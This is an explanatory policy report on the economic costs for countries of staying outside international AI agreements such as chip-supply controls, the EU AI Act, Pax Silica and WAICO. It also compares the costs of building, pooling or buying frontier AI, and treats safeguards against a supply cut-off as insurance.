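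Being put on FATF's "grey list" of countries with weak controls can be expensive even without a tariff, because foreign banks become more cautious about dealing with those countries. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold, economists writing for the IMF in 2021, estimated that capital inflows fall by 7.6% of GDP on average when a country is listed. This figure measures foreign money coming in, not national income, and grey-listed countries often have other problems too. But if banks and insurers treated the lack of an AI certificate the same way, a country could lose a lot of investment before any government restricted its exports.

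Certification might suit a country that bans AI, since its laws already forbid what other countries only regulate. The country would still have to show that the ban works, which is difficult when residents can reach foreign models through a VPN. If inspectors decided that its firms were secretly using AI, it could lose its certificate and have its exports treated like those of a country with no AI rules.

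Another approach is to control the supply of chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) suggests a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the NPT. An international agency would check how each country regulates frontier AI, and only countries that passed could import the most advanced chips. Each chip would have a unique identity in a registry, and auditors would check at random that chips were where they should be.

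Belfield argues that chips are easier to control than nuclear equipment. Each item that nuclear suppliers restrict has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. He admits that the case for the agreement would be much weaker if developers no longer needed ever more computing power to make progress.

A country outside the agreement could keep using the chips it already had. On the four-year replacement cycle that the Carnegie data-centre model assumes, all of them would be due for replacement within about four years of the supply stopping. Residents could still use models that run abroad, unless members blocked that too. The agreement would therefore hurt a country that hosts data centres much more than one that only buys AI services.

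Outsiders would lose most under *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research organisation. The United States and China would lead a coalition to stop progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Only members could own or run the relevant AI chips. Members could also act against any country about to develop superintelligence, even one that had not joined, with force as a last resort.

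| Proposal | What a country must do to belong | What an outsider would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Certification of countries | Pass an inspection of its AI laws | Exports made with AI, and possibly imports of AI chips |
| Secure Chips Agreement | Have an approved system for regulating frontier AI | Imports of the most advanced chips |
| Superintelligence draft | Stop work towards superintelligence and accept checks on its chips | All relevant AI chips, and the freedom to develop superintelligence |

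Refusing to sign the superintelligence draft would not exempt a country from its limits. A country with no frontier developer would give up little by signing, and it would keep its supply of chips. A country that uses no AI would benefit instead from the shared protection against a dangerous system, and it has no AI industry to give up.

### What outsiders lose in late 2026

No government has adopted any of these proposals. Chesterman describes the international response to AI as "overwhelmingly non-binding" and very uneven. In 2024 the United Nations estimated that only the seven members of the G7 belonged to all seven of the most important AI initiatives, while about a hundred countries belonged to none. So many governments would probably not have stayed out if doing so had hurt them much.

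A country that stays outside an international AI agreement may face a legal penalty, such as losing access to a market, or it may lose only its say in decisions that affect it.

| Arrangement | Who can take part | Legal penalty for outsiders | Loss of voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | EU members make the law | AI that breaks the rules cannot be sold in the EU | No vote on the rules |
| Council of Europe convention | Its members, the other states that drafted it, and countries they invite | None | No vote at meetings of the parties |
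| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | Every UN member can join the Dialogue | None | None, unless a country stays away |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Countries the network admits | None | No say in joint testing |
| Pax Silica | Countries the American-led group admits | None so far | No seat in its working groups |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Any sovereign state | None | No say in how it develops |

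The EU AI Act is an enforceable law, not an agreement that foreign governments can sign. A company from any country must follow it to sell AI in the EU. It can also apply to a company abroad if people in the EU use its AI's output. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher.

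These penalties depend on the product, not on the government's policy. A Kenyan firm whose AI meets the rules can sell it in Germany even if Kenya has no AI law, and a firm that uses no AI has nothing to comply with. The club formula still gives a rough idea of what the EU market is worth. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a country's sales of AI products to the EU equal 2% of its GDP, and that losing them would cost it a quarter of that amount, or 0.5% of GDP, after workers and capital had moved to other uses. Complying then makes sense if it costs the country's firms less than 0.5% of GDP in total.

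Countries outside the EU have no vote on its rules. Norway follows most of the EU's single-market law in exchange for market access but does not vote on any of it. Lacking a vote on AI rules might not matter much to a country with few exporters to Europe, but a country whose software firms depend on European customers has to follow whatever the EU decides.

The Council of Europe, a 46-member human-rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Parties must make sure that AI used by public bodies respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The convention takes effect after five ratifications, three of them from Council members, and contains no trade penalty. Countries could influence the text without belonging to the Council. According to *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the drafters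 included the United States, Canada, Japan and Mexico as observers, and six other non-members, among them Costa Rica, Peru and Uruguay.

The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) describes how the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel gives advice and the Dialogue is a forum for discussion, so neither can oblige a government to do anything. The Dialogue is open to every UN member, though any of them can decline to take part. The United States voted against the appointment of the panel's members in February 2026 and suffered no penalty.

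The network of AI safety institutes began in November 2024 with ten members, including Britain, Japan, Singapore and Kenya. Its members compare ways of testing models and run some tests together. A country outside the network learns about this work later and has no say in what the members test for, but it can still read the results they publish. A country without an institute can also contribute in other ways, as Chile, Nigeria, the Philippines and Rwanda did when they nominated experts to advise Bengio and colleagues on their safety report.

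### Pax Silica and China's organisation

Pax Silica could eventually matter more to outsiders than the other groups, because its members control much of the supply chain for AI chips. By June 2026, 35 countries had signed its joint statement on AI, according to IANS's *AI security* (2026). Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge, wants it to produce "tangible projects", including a $50 million logistics system for Panama and an economic security zone in the Philippines.

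In November, ten of Pax Silica's 24 members signed a further declaration on protecting sensitive technology. Combs (2026), in *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*, lists the signatories as the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the Emirates. The other 14 members are outside this inner group. The declaration sets up five working groups but imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026).

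For now, a country loses no chips under the San Francisco Declaration by staying out. China's Science and Technology Daily therefore exaggerated when it objected in *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) that the signatories were building "an exclusive small circle" and blockading the AI supply chain. But the working groups could develop common rules on who may buy sensitive technology, and outsiders would have no part in writing them.

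Members have not gained much either. Britain, Japan and South Korea all belonged to Pax Silica in June, and the American cut-off still applied to them. *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) reports that questions remain about who will pay for and oversee a proposed $250 million fund. Even if the fund materialises, it will equal only a fortieth of the lifetime value of the single American data centre in the Carnegie team's example.

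Membership can also be unpopular at home. *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that tens of thousands of people in the Philippines have protested against the group's planned hub, which would be the size of 3,000 football fields. A government that declined such a project would avoid the protests but lose the investment.

Eight more countries, including Iran, Tanzania and Viet Nam, signed the founding agreement of China's World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) at the end of July (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives*, 2026). By November it had 38 founding members. China was the first of them to approve the agreement, and the organisation was not yet fully operating (EconoTimes, *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement*, 2026).

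The benefits of joining WAICO are still vague. At its launch, President Xi Jinping promised 5,000 places in AI training over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). But he offered them to developing countries and did not mention membership as a condition. If about 130 countries shared the places equally, each could send roughly eight people a year, so a country would lose little by missing out.

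A country that first stays out of WAICO can also join later more easily than it could join most Western groups. In *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) compared 15 international AI arrangements just before WAICO was founded. They scored each on its emphasis on sovereignty, development and openness, minus its emphasis on rights and safety. WAICO scored +2.0 and the EU AI Act −2.0. Groups that admit only countries with shared values tended to concentrate on rights and safety, whereas WAICO's proposed design did not require members to share values.

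Most of the paper's authors work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and they judged WAICO by its stated plans, which tend to sound more generous than finished rules. Still, the difference in who may join affects how risky it is to wait. A government can postpone joining an organisation that admits any sovereign state, but if it stays out of a selective group, the members may later refuse to admit it or ask for more in return.

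### Whether members would enforce a penalty

An outsider weighs the cost of complying against the penalty it expects, not the one written in the treaty. If it sees only a 50% chance that members will impose their 5% tariff, the limit of 1.5% of GDP in the earlier example falls to 0.75%.

Large countries have good reason to doubt that penalties for staying out will last. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, the main exporters of nuclear technology formed a group to restrict such sales, and for three decades India could buy little from most of them. In 2008 the group exempted India at Washington's urging, although India had not joined the NPT. A small country with less to offer as a customer or an ally could not count on the same treatment.

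A uniform tariff on outsiders would also conflict with the WTO's rule that a member must treat other members' goods alike. Nordhaus recognised that his climate club would need changes to trade law. The Montreal Protocol was easier to defend because its ban applied to the harmful chemicals and products containing them. An AI club could restrict chips on similar grounds, particularly if it relied on national security exceptions, but it would have more trouble justifying tariffs on unrelated goods such as shoes.

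Penalties also hurt the countries that impose them, but a small tariff does so only slightly. Suppose a member's imports from outsiders are worth 5% of its GDP, and a 5% tariff reduces them by a tenth. Buyers pay more, but most of that money goes to their own government. The net loss is about:

½ × 5% × 0.5% of GDP = 0.0125% of GDP

If outsiders lower their prices to keep their customers, the member could even come out ahead, unless they retaliate.

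Refusing to trade with outsiders at all is much more expensive for members. Countries that control a chokepoint in the chip supply chain, such as Taiwan and the Netherlands, can therefore stay outside more safely than others, at least until members find another supplier. The members' own chipmakers would also lose sales if they stopped selling to outsiders, and would press their governments for exceptions.

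### Private firms and small states

Treaties bind governments, but a few private companies decide what frontier AI to build and when to release it. Twelve of them published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, though most such measures are still voluntary, according to Bengio and colleagues. A company could also move to a country that hasn't joined the treaty.

This objection is weaker for the United States and China, which can control their own developers, as Washington did in June. Chesterman points out that states still have formidable powers over markets, infrastructure and companies. A developer that moved abroad would also need chips, which members could refuse to supply. The objection is much stronger for a country with no developer of its own. If it joins, it can promise to regulate frontier companies, but it has authority only over their local business.

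Small states may have little influence even as members. Under the superintelligence draft, the United States and China would be the first members of the council that runs the agreement. The council could later admit others with significant power or leverage over AI. The drafters want a small council because it can react quickly. A country like Uruguay would have to accept the council's decisions whether it joined or not, so it would lose almost no influence by staying out.

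At WAICO's launch, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, said that "every nation needs a seat at the table", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Small countries gain more from a seat if they bargain together. Developing countries obtained the ozone fund while the Montreal Protocol still needed China and India to join, and much smaller countries benefited from it too. Countries that need AI chips could bargain in the same way for guaranteed supplies or help with inspections. They would have to act early, because once a club's members buy most of an outsider's exports, the outsider can no longer gain much by threatening to stay out.

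## What building, pooling or buying frontier AI costs instead

A country that does not use frontier AI gives up what AI would have added to its income, but it also saves what it would have paid to get it:

cost of opting out = gain from AI − price of taking part

In the IMF's high scenario, AI raises the income of a country like Italy by about 3% by the tenth year. Opting out costs the country 2.9% if taking part costs 0.1% of GDP a year, but leaves it better off if taking part costs 5%. The price of taking part depends mostly on whether the country builds frontier AI alone, builds it with others or buys it from abroad.

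### Building alone

The cost of the final training run for a leading model has grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016, and 3.5-fold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI figures that Woodward and Rogoyski cite. The Oxford Martin School blueprint projects the slower rate from 2025 onward. A model of fixed ability gets cheaper to train, because better methods halve the computing power it needs about every eight months. The last column applies that halving to the 2025 run and assumes that the price of computing power does not fall.

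| Year | Leading training run | Leading computing cluster | Repeating the 2025 run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $0.5 billion | $3.0 billion | $480 million |
| 2026 | $1.1 billion | $5.7 billion | $170 million |
| 2027 | $2.8 billion | $10.8 billion | $60 million |
| 2028 | $6.6 billion | $20.6 billion | $21 million |

A determined government can therefore afford an old model, but by 2028 the newest one is projected to cost about 300 times as much. The projections are rough. At the faster growth rate, the 2028 run would cost about $21 billion instead of $6.6 billion, and Epoch AI warns that its method has significant limitations.

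A training run is also only part of the cost. A developer pays for failed experiments, staff and a cluster that loses value as better chips appear. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a cluster of 100,000 chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion and a one-gigawatt data centre nearly $40 billion. Some of their figures come from consultancy blogs, so they are more reliable as orders of magnitude than as exact sums.

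Few countries own computing clusters on this scale. In October 2025 the United States had clusters equivalent to 1,079,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and China had 231,000, according to the Oxford Martin School. The other six members of the G7 had 79,000 between them. Britain's largest public AI computer, Isambard-AI, draws about 5 megawatts, while a frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much.

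Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that no country except the United States and China is credibly on the way to building frontier AI independently. They think a country that starts with little would be making a mistake to try, even if it could borrow the money. It would need power stations that take years to build, it would lack researchers and the leading laboratories' experience, and it would have to spend more every year to keep up. The same money would buy far more security if the government spent it on protecting its existing computer systems.

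### What governments have funded

Governments have announced many national AI projects, most of them small. CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026) tracks government-backed projects outside the United States and China. By mid-2026 it listed 184 projects in 67 countries, up from one in January 2023, according to CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026). But 40% of those countries had only one project.

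Investment is even more concentrated. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* reports that the ten largest spenders account for about 90% of disclosed investment, with the United Arab Emirates and Japan alone accounting for nearly two-thirds. Outside the top ten, a country's total rarely exceeds a few hundred million dollars, which would not have paid for the leading training run of 2025. Even these totals overstate actual spending, because they include budgets and announcements.

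About three-fifths of the projects are for infrastructure, such as data centres and supercomputers. More than three-fifths of infrastructure and model projects have a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partnerships include an American company, so roughly half of these projects depend on an American firm in some way. Nvidia supplies chips to 45% of the infrastructure projects. CNAS concludes that a national data centre moves a country's dependence on American technology from cloud services to chips.

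Some countries train their own models from scratch. SK Telecom, a South Korean phone company, led a consortium that trained A.X K1 on up to 1,536 Nvidia chips over about 73 days. At an assumed rental price of $3 per chip per hour, that is at most $8 million of computing time, less than a fiftieth of the leading training run of 2025. CNAS judges that all such national models lag far behind the frontier, though some are good at particular jobs. For example, the Swiss canton of Ticino adapted Switzerland's national model, Apertus, to translate confidential documents, and the adapted model did this better than one of Meta's Llama models.

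### A joint project for $500 billion

Training a model costs the same however many people use it, so countries can share the cost. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, a short version of the Oxford blueprint, compares training to writing a book and using the model to printing copies. Several countries can pay for the writing together, then each can print as many copies as it needs.

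*The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026), written days after the American cut-off of June 2026, estimates that reaching the frontier this way would cost a group of democracies about $500 billion over four years.

| Item | Cost in billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | 275–300 |
| Payments to keep voters and industries on side | 80 |
| Staff | 65 |
| Buying existing AI companies | 25 |
| Rented computing power and existing supercomputers | 25 |
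| Electricity and grid improvements | 13 |
| Foreign AI agents for the first 18 months | 3 |

Leicht claims only to have the order of magnitude right, and some items do not quite add up. He budgets $10 billion for 150 senior researchers, but at the pay he proposes, $5 million to $8 million a year, they would cost $3 billion to $5 billion. This hardly affects the total, more than half of which is for about 3 million chips and the buildings to house them. For comparison, State Street's *Why Asia May Be the Biggest Winner of the Global AI Boom* cites projections that the big American cloud companies will spend $697 billion in 2026 alone. Much of that is for serving customers, which the joint project would not have to do at first.

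Leicht considers the European Union, Canada and Australia the most likely members. He would also invite Britain, Japan and South Korea, but doubts they would risk their security ties with Washington. The table spreads the $500 billion evenly over four years and uses rounded 2025 GDP figures.

| Who pays | Combined GDP | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Italy alone | $2.5 trillion | 5% of GDP |
| EU, Canada and Australia | $25 trillion | 0.5% |
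| The same group with Britain, Japan and South Korea | $35 trillion | 0.4% |

If Italy built alone, the yearly cost would exceed its entire gain from AI by the tenth year in the IMF's high scenario, so it would do better to abstain. The coalition could afford 0.5% of GDP. Germany alone approved a €500 billion infrastructure fund in 2025, though it will spend the money over twelve years. The coalition's spending would probably continue after year four, because Leicht expects the project to need subsidies until it can win customers from American developers.

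### Speed, control and who pays

Leicht thinks the project could have a frontier model about two years after its launch. That is optimistic for anything that needs new buildings. In the Carnegie study described earlier, a data centre in Germany took 42 months from project start to first running chips. To save time, Leicht proposes renting computing power at first and building in whichever member countries can go fastest. He points out that Germany built liquefied gas terminals within ten months in 2022, when it had to replace Russian supplies.

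International projects also tend to be slow because every member has to agree. The Oxford Martin School lists ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in France, among its precedents. Its members signed the agreement in 2006, and research operations are now expected to start in 2034. The blueprint therefore recommends giving appointed leaders freedom to run the project under government oversight. Leicht would likewise keep civil servants out of the technical work and have each country appoint a senior official to deal with it.

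Control is a harder problem, because the project would run on American chips. Washington could refuse to export them, or offer one member of the coalition a better deal to leave. Leicht suggests that the coalition threaten to withhold the lithography machines and materials that Nvidia's suppliers need, so that Nvidia lobbies for the exports to continue. He calls this a highly risky bet, since it uses bargaining power that members could have used to secure guaranteed access to American models. The coalition would also need American AI agents to write its code until its own were good enough, and their developers might refuse to sell to a rival.

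Governments would have to pay most of the bill, because investors outside the United States do not fund ventures of this size. Leicht compares the arrangement to Airbus, the European aircraft maker, in which governments took the early risk and ended up owning a valuable company. Members would commit most of their money at the start, so that leaving would mean losing it. Under the Oxford Martin School blueprint, countries could contribute chips, data or staff as well as money, and would receive rights to the models in proportion to their contributions. That works only if the project keeps the model weights private, because countries that contributed nothing could also use published weights.

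The two plans differ on how much investment is enough. The Oxford Martin School thinks Europe's existing and planned computers could probably produce frontier models in the next few years, though staying at the frontier would take much more investment. Europe's plans include five "gigafactories" with over 100,000 chips each, or roughly a sixth of the chips that Leicht thinks necessary. The Oxford Martin School cites the Chinese company DeepSeek as evidence that clever methods can replace some of the spending. Leicht replies that the low cost figures for DeepSeek cover only the final training run and leave out the experiments before it.

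They also disagree about whether a project that missed the frontier would be worthwhile. The blueprint says it would still attract researchers and build up useful data and skills. Leicht thinks it would be nearly worthless for its main purpose, because if Washington keeps selling its best models, members could buy them, and if it stops, a weaker model would not protect them. He is probably right as long as Chinese companies give away models only a few months behind the frontier. If those companies stopped, a joint model six months behind could be the best one its members could get.

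Leicht does not expect any government to try. He set out the price partly to show how unlikely the project is, and for now he recommends negotiating access instead.

### Buying with safeguards

Most countries will buy frontier AI from American companies, and their main extra cost will be protecting themselves against losing access to it. Woodward and Rogoyski give rough costs for what a country without its own frontier models can buy.

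| Safeguard | Rough cost | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic computers that run open-weight or licensed models | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Losing access to foreign models |
| Legal control over data and power to inspect AI systems | Modest | Foreign access to sensitive data |
| Open-weight models adapted to national languages | Under $10 million each | Companies neglecting small markets |
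| Independent testing and trained staff | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Buying AI that the state cannot judge or operate |

They advise important organisations to use at least two suppliers, preferably one American and one Chinese, and to regularly practise switching to a stored open-weight model. Even the United States, which can cut others off, is taking similar precautions. In June 2026, the White House told American national security agencies to use models from diverse suppliers.

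Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips to run Kimi K3, one of the largest open models. At an assumed $50,000 per chip, 64 chips would cost $3.2 million, which a ministry could afford. Serving a whole health service or banking system would take many more chips.

Domestic data centres protect a country less than their location suggests. Chatham House says they bring partial gains in sovereignty even if foreign firms build them, but it also points out that under the American CLOUD Act of 2018, US authorities can require an American company to hand over data it stores abroad. A ministry that wants to keep tax records from Washington therefore needs a data centre that no American company operates. Protection against a cut-off depends more on whether the computers hold a model that nobody abroad can switch off.

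Governments can also negotiate guaranteed access to frontier AI. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest asking the countries that produce it for published criteria, advance consultation, exemptions for allies and compensation if they break the agreement. Signing such an agreement costs little, but Leicht doubts that economic ties or agreements would restrain the current American administration.

### How much the insurance is worth

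Allas (2026), in *AI and sovereignty*, treats this extra spending as insurance. Without any allowance for risk aversion, the most a country should pay each year is:

maximum yearly cost = yearly chance of a cut-off × loss that the safeguard prevents

If there is a 5% chance each year of losing 2% of GDP, complete protection is worth at most 0.1% of GDP a year (5% × 2%). A fallback that prevents half the loss is worth 0.05%.

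People usually pay more than the average loss for insurance, but for a loss of this size the difference is tiny. With fairly strong risk aversion (a coefficient of 3 in the standard formula), the most worth paying rises from 0.1% to 0.103% of GDP. The difference is much larger for a disaster, where a 5% chance of losing 20% of GDP would justify spending about 1.4% of GDP instead of 1%. The calculation assumes that everyone shares the loss equally, so it understates the value of protecting a hospital whose patients would suffer most of the harm.

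Allas argues that the loss is often smaller than people fear, because a country can nearly always find a substitute. It can buy a similar product elsewhere, make it differently, go back to an older technology or, at great expense, build its own. Navies, for example, can still navigate without satellites. So the 2% should be what the country would lose after switching to its best alternative, not the whole value of AI.

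Suppose a country with a GDP of $500 billion spends $200 million on domestic computers that last four years, and $30 million a year on staff and testing. These amounts are invented but within Woodward and Rogoyski's ranges. Together, these safeguards cost $80 million a year, or 0.016% of GDP. If a cut-off would reduce GDP by 2% and the safeguards would prevent half of that loss, they pay for themselves when the chance of a cut-off is above 1.6% a year. A country with a GDP of $20 billion would pay 0.4% of its GDP for the same package, far more than the protection is worth. It would do better to share the computers with its neighbours.

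The joint project is much harder to justify as insurance. It costs 0.5% of GDP a year, so preventing a 2% loss would justify it only if that loss had at least a 25% chance of happening each year. Even in the earlier example of a year-long cut-off, a country with a fallback lost about 6% of its income. If the chance of such a cut-off were 5% a year, preventing that loss would be worth only 0.3% of income a year.

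The project makes sense only if a country expects to lose far more. In the Chokepoint World example, going without frontier models cost 17% of income. If the project had a one-in-four chance of success, spending 0.5% of GDP a year on it would be worthwhile for a country that put the chance of such a world above about 12%. Leicht's case for the project depends on that kind of future. Allas adds that sovereignty can be useful even when nothing goes wrong, because domestic projects create skills and bargaining power. These benefits would lower the 12% threshold somewhat.

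### Oxford Economics' estimates for Asia-Pacific

*The economics of sovereign AI* (2026), the Oxford Economics study of Asia-Pacific mentioned earlier, estimates that its strictest policy, a wholly domestic AI supply chain, would cost far more than safeguards. The economists first estimate how many firms in each country use AI and how that share will grow. According to the technical appendix, they then estimate how much computing power each country needs by dividing up the world's 2024 stock according to AI adoption and GDP. Stricter rules require more of that computing power to be located at home, which gives the direct cost of buildings, chips, software and training. The rules also slow adoption, by an amount that depends on how closed a country's digital market is, how much it limits foreign ownership and how long construction takes. Finally, the economists convert the lower adoption into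 lost productivity and GDP.

| Cost of the strictest policy | Japan | India | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct cost, 2025–2035 | $149.7 billion | $102.5 billion | $29.1 billion |
| Direct cost as a share of GDP over the period | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Lost GDP by 2035 | $58.2 billion | $54.7 billion | $23.5 billion |

The first two rows and the losses for Japan and India come from Mohanty. The loss for Singapore comes from Siew (2026), *With global uncertainty, AI sovereignty bubbles up as a priority in Asia-Pacific*. Siew reports that 9.6% of firms in Singapore would be using AI by 2035, compared with 43.8% under an open policy.

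The last row could show cumulative losses or losses in 2035 alone. The earlier estimate of 0.1% of GDP for Japan treated its loss as cumulative, following Computer Weekly's *Strict sovereign AI policies could cost APAC economies billions*. But Siew says Singapore's $23.5 billion equals 3.2% of its economy, which is true only of a single year's GDP. If the figures are for 2035 alone, Japan's loss is about 1.2% of that year's GDP, roughly ten times the cumulative estimate. The single-year reading also fits better with Henry Worthington of Oxford Economics telling Computer Weekly that slower adoption probably causes more of the damage than the spending does.

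The strictest policy is very poor insurance, whether Singapore's loss is cumulative or for a single year. If the loss is cumulative, the policy costs about 0.7% of GDP a year, including the direct cost. That would be justified only if Singapore faced at least a 35% chance each year of losing 2% of GDP. If the loss is for a single year, the policy costs Singapore more in 2035 than the cut-off would.

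The AI Adoption Initiative, which Computer Weekly describes as a global community of AI policy experts, commissioned the study. As its name suggests, the group wants AI to spread, so it had reason to welcome large estimates of what restrictions cost. Mohanty has worked for Amazon, which sells the cloud services that strict rules would exclude, and for several British government departments. These ties don't make the numbers wrong, but the study's most important step, estimating how much stricter rules lower adoption, relies heavily on the economists' judgement.

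The study also leaves out China, which has succeeded with a highly restricted market, because Worthington says it is too large for others to copy. That is fair, but it means the estimates describe countries where restrictions were always likely to be expensive.

### The dispute over sovereign AI

Supporters of sovereign AI mostly do not favour the policy that looks worst in these estimates. Brookings' *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (2026) defines sovereignty as a range of strategies that help a country make independent decisions about AI. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) accepts that every country will depend on American or Chinese technology. It recommends that a middle power specialise in part of the supply chain, align with one of the two powers, share sovereignty with other countries, or hedge by using AI from several places.

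Oxford Economics also wants countries to govern AI without owning all of it. The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* describes a three-way trade-off between domestic control, access to the frontier and coherent policy, in which no state can maximize all three. So the two sides broadly agree about the extremes but disagree about how much control to buy in between.

Spending public money on domestic AI and excluding foreign AI are separate policies, and most of the losses in the Oxford Economics study come from excluding foreign AI. South Korea illustrates the difference. Chatham House reports that its government announced $75 billion for sovereign AI in June 2025, and that its lead strategist wanted control of the whole supply chain so that no critical part depended on a foreign company. Worthington uses South Korea as his example of a country whose rules are doing economic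 harm, because security requirements long kept foreign cloud companies out of government work. The government has recently begun to let those companies do some of that work.

Chatham House also gives reasons for sovereign AI that GDP does not measure. Governments want public services that work in local languages, models that reflect their own laws and values, and less exposure to foreign surveillance. Indonesia's Sahabat-AI models, for example, support the country's local languages, and Spain's Alia works in Basque and Galician. A country can adapt an open-weight model for such a purpose for less than $10 million, without restricting foreign AI or waiting for the economists to agree.
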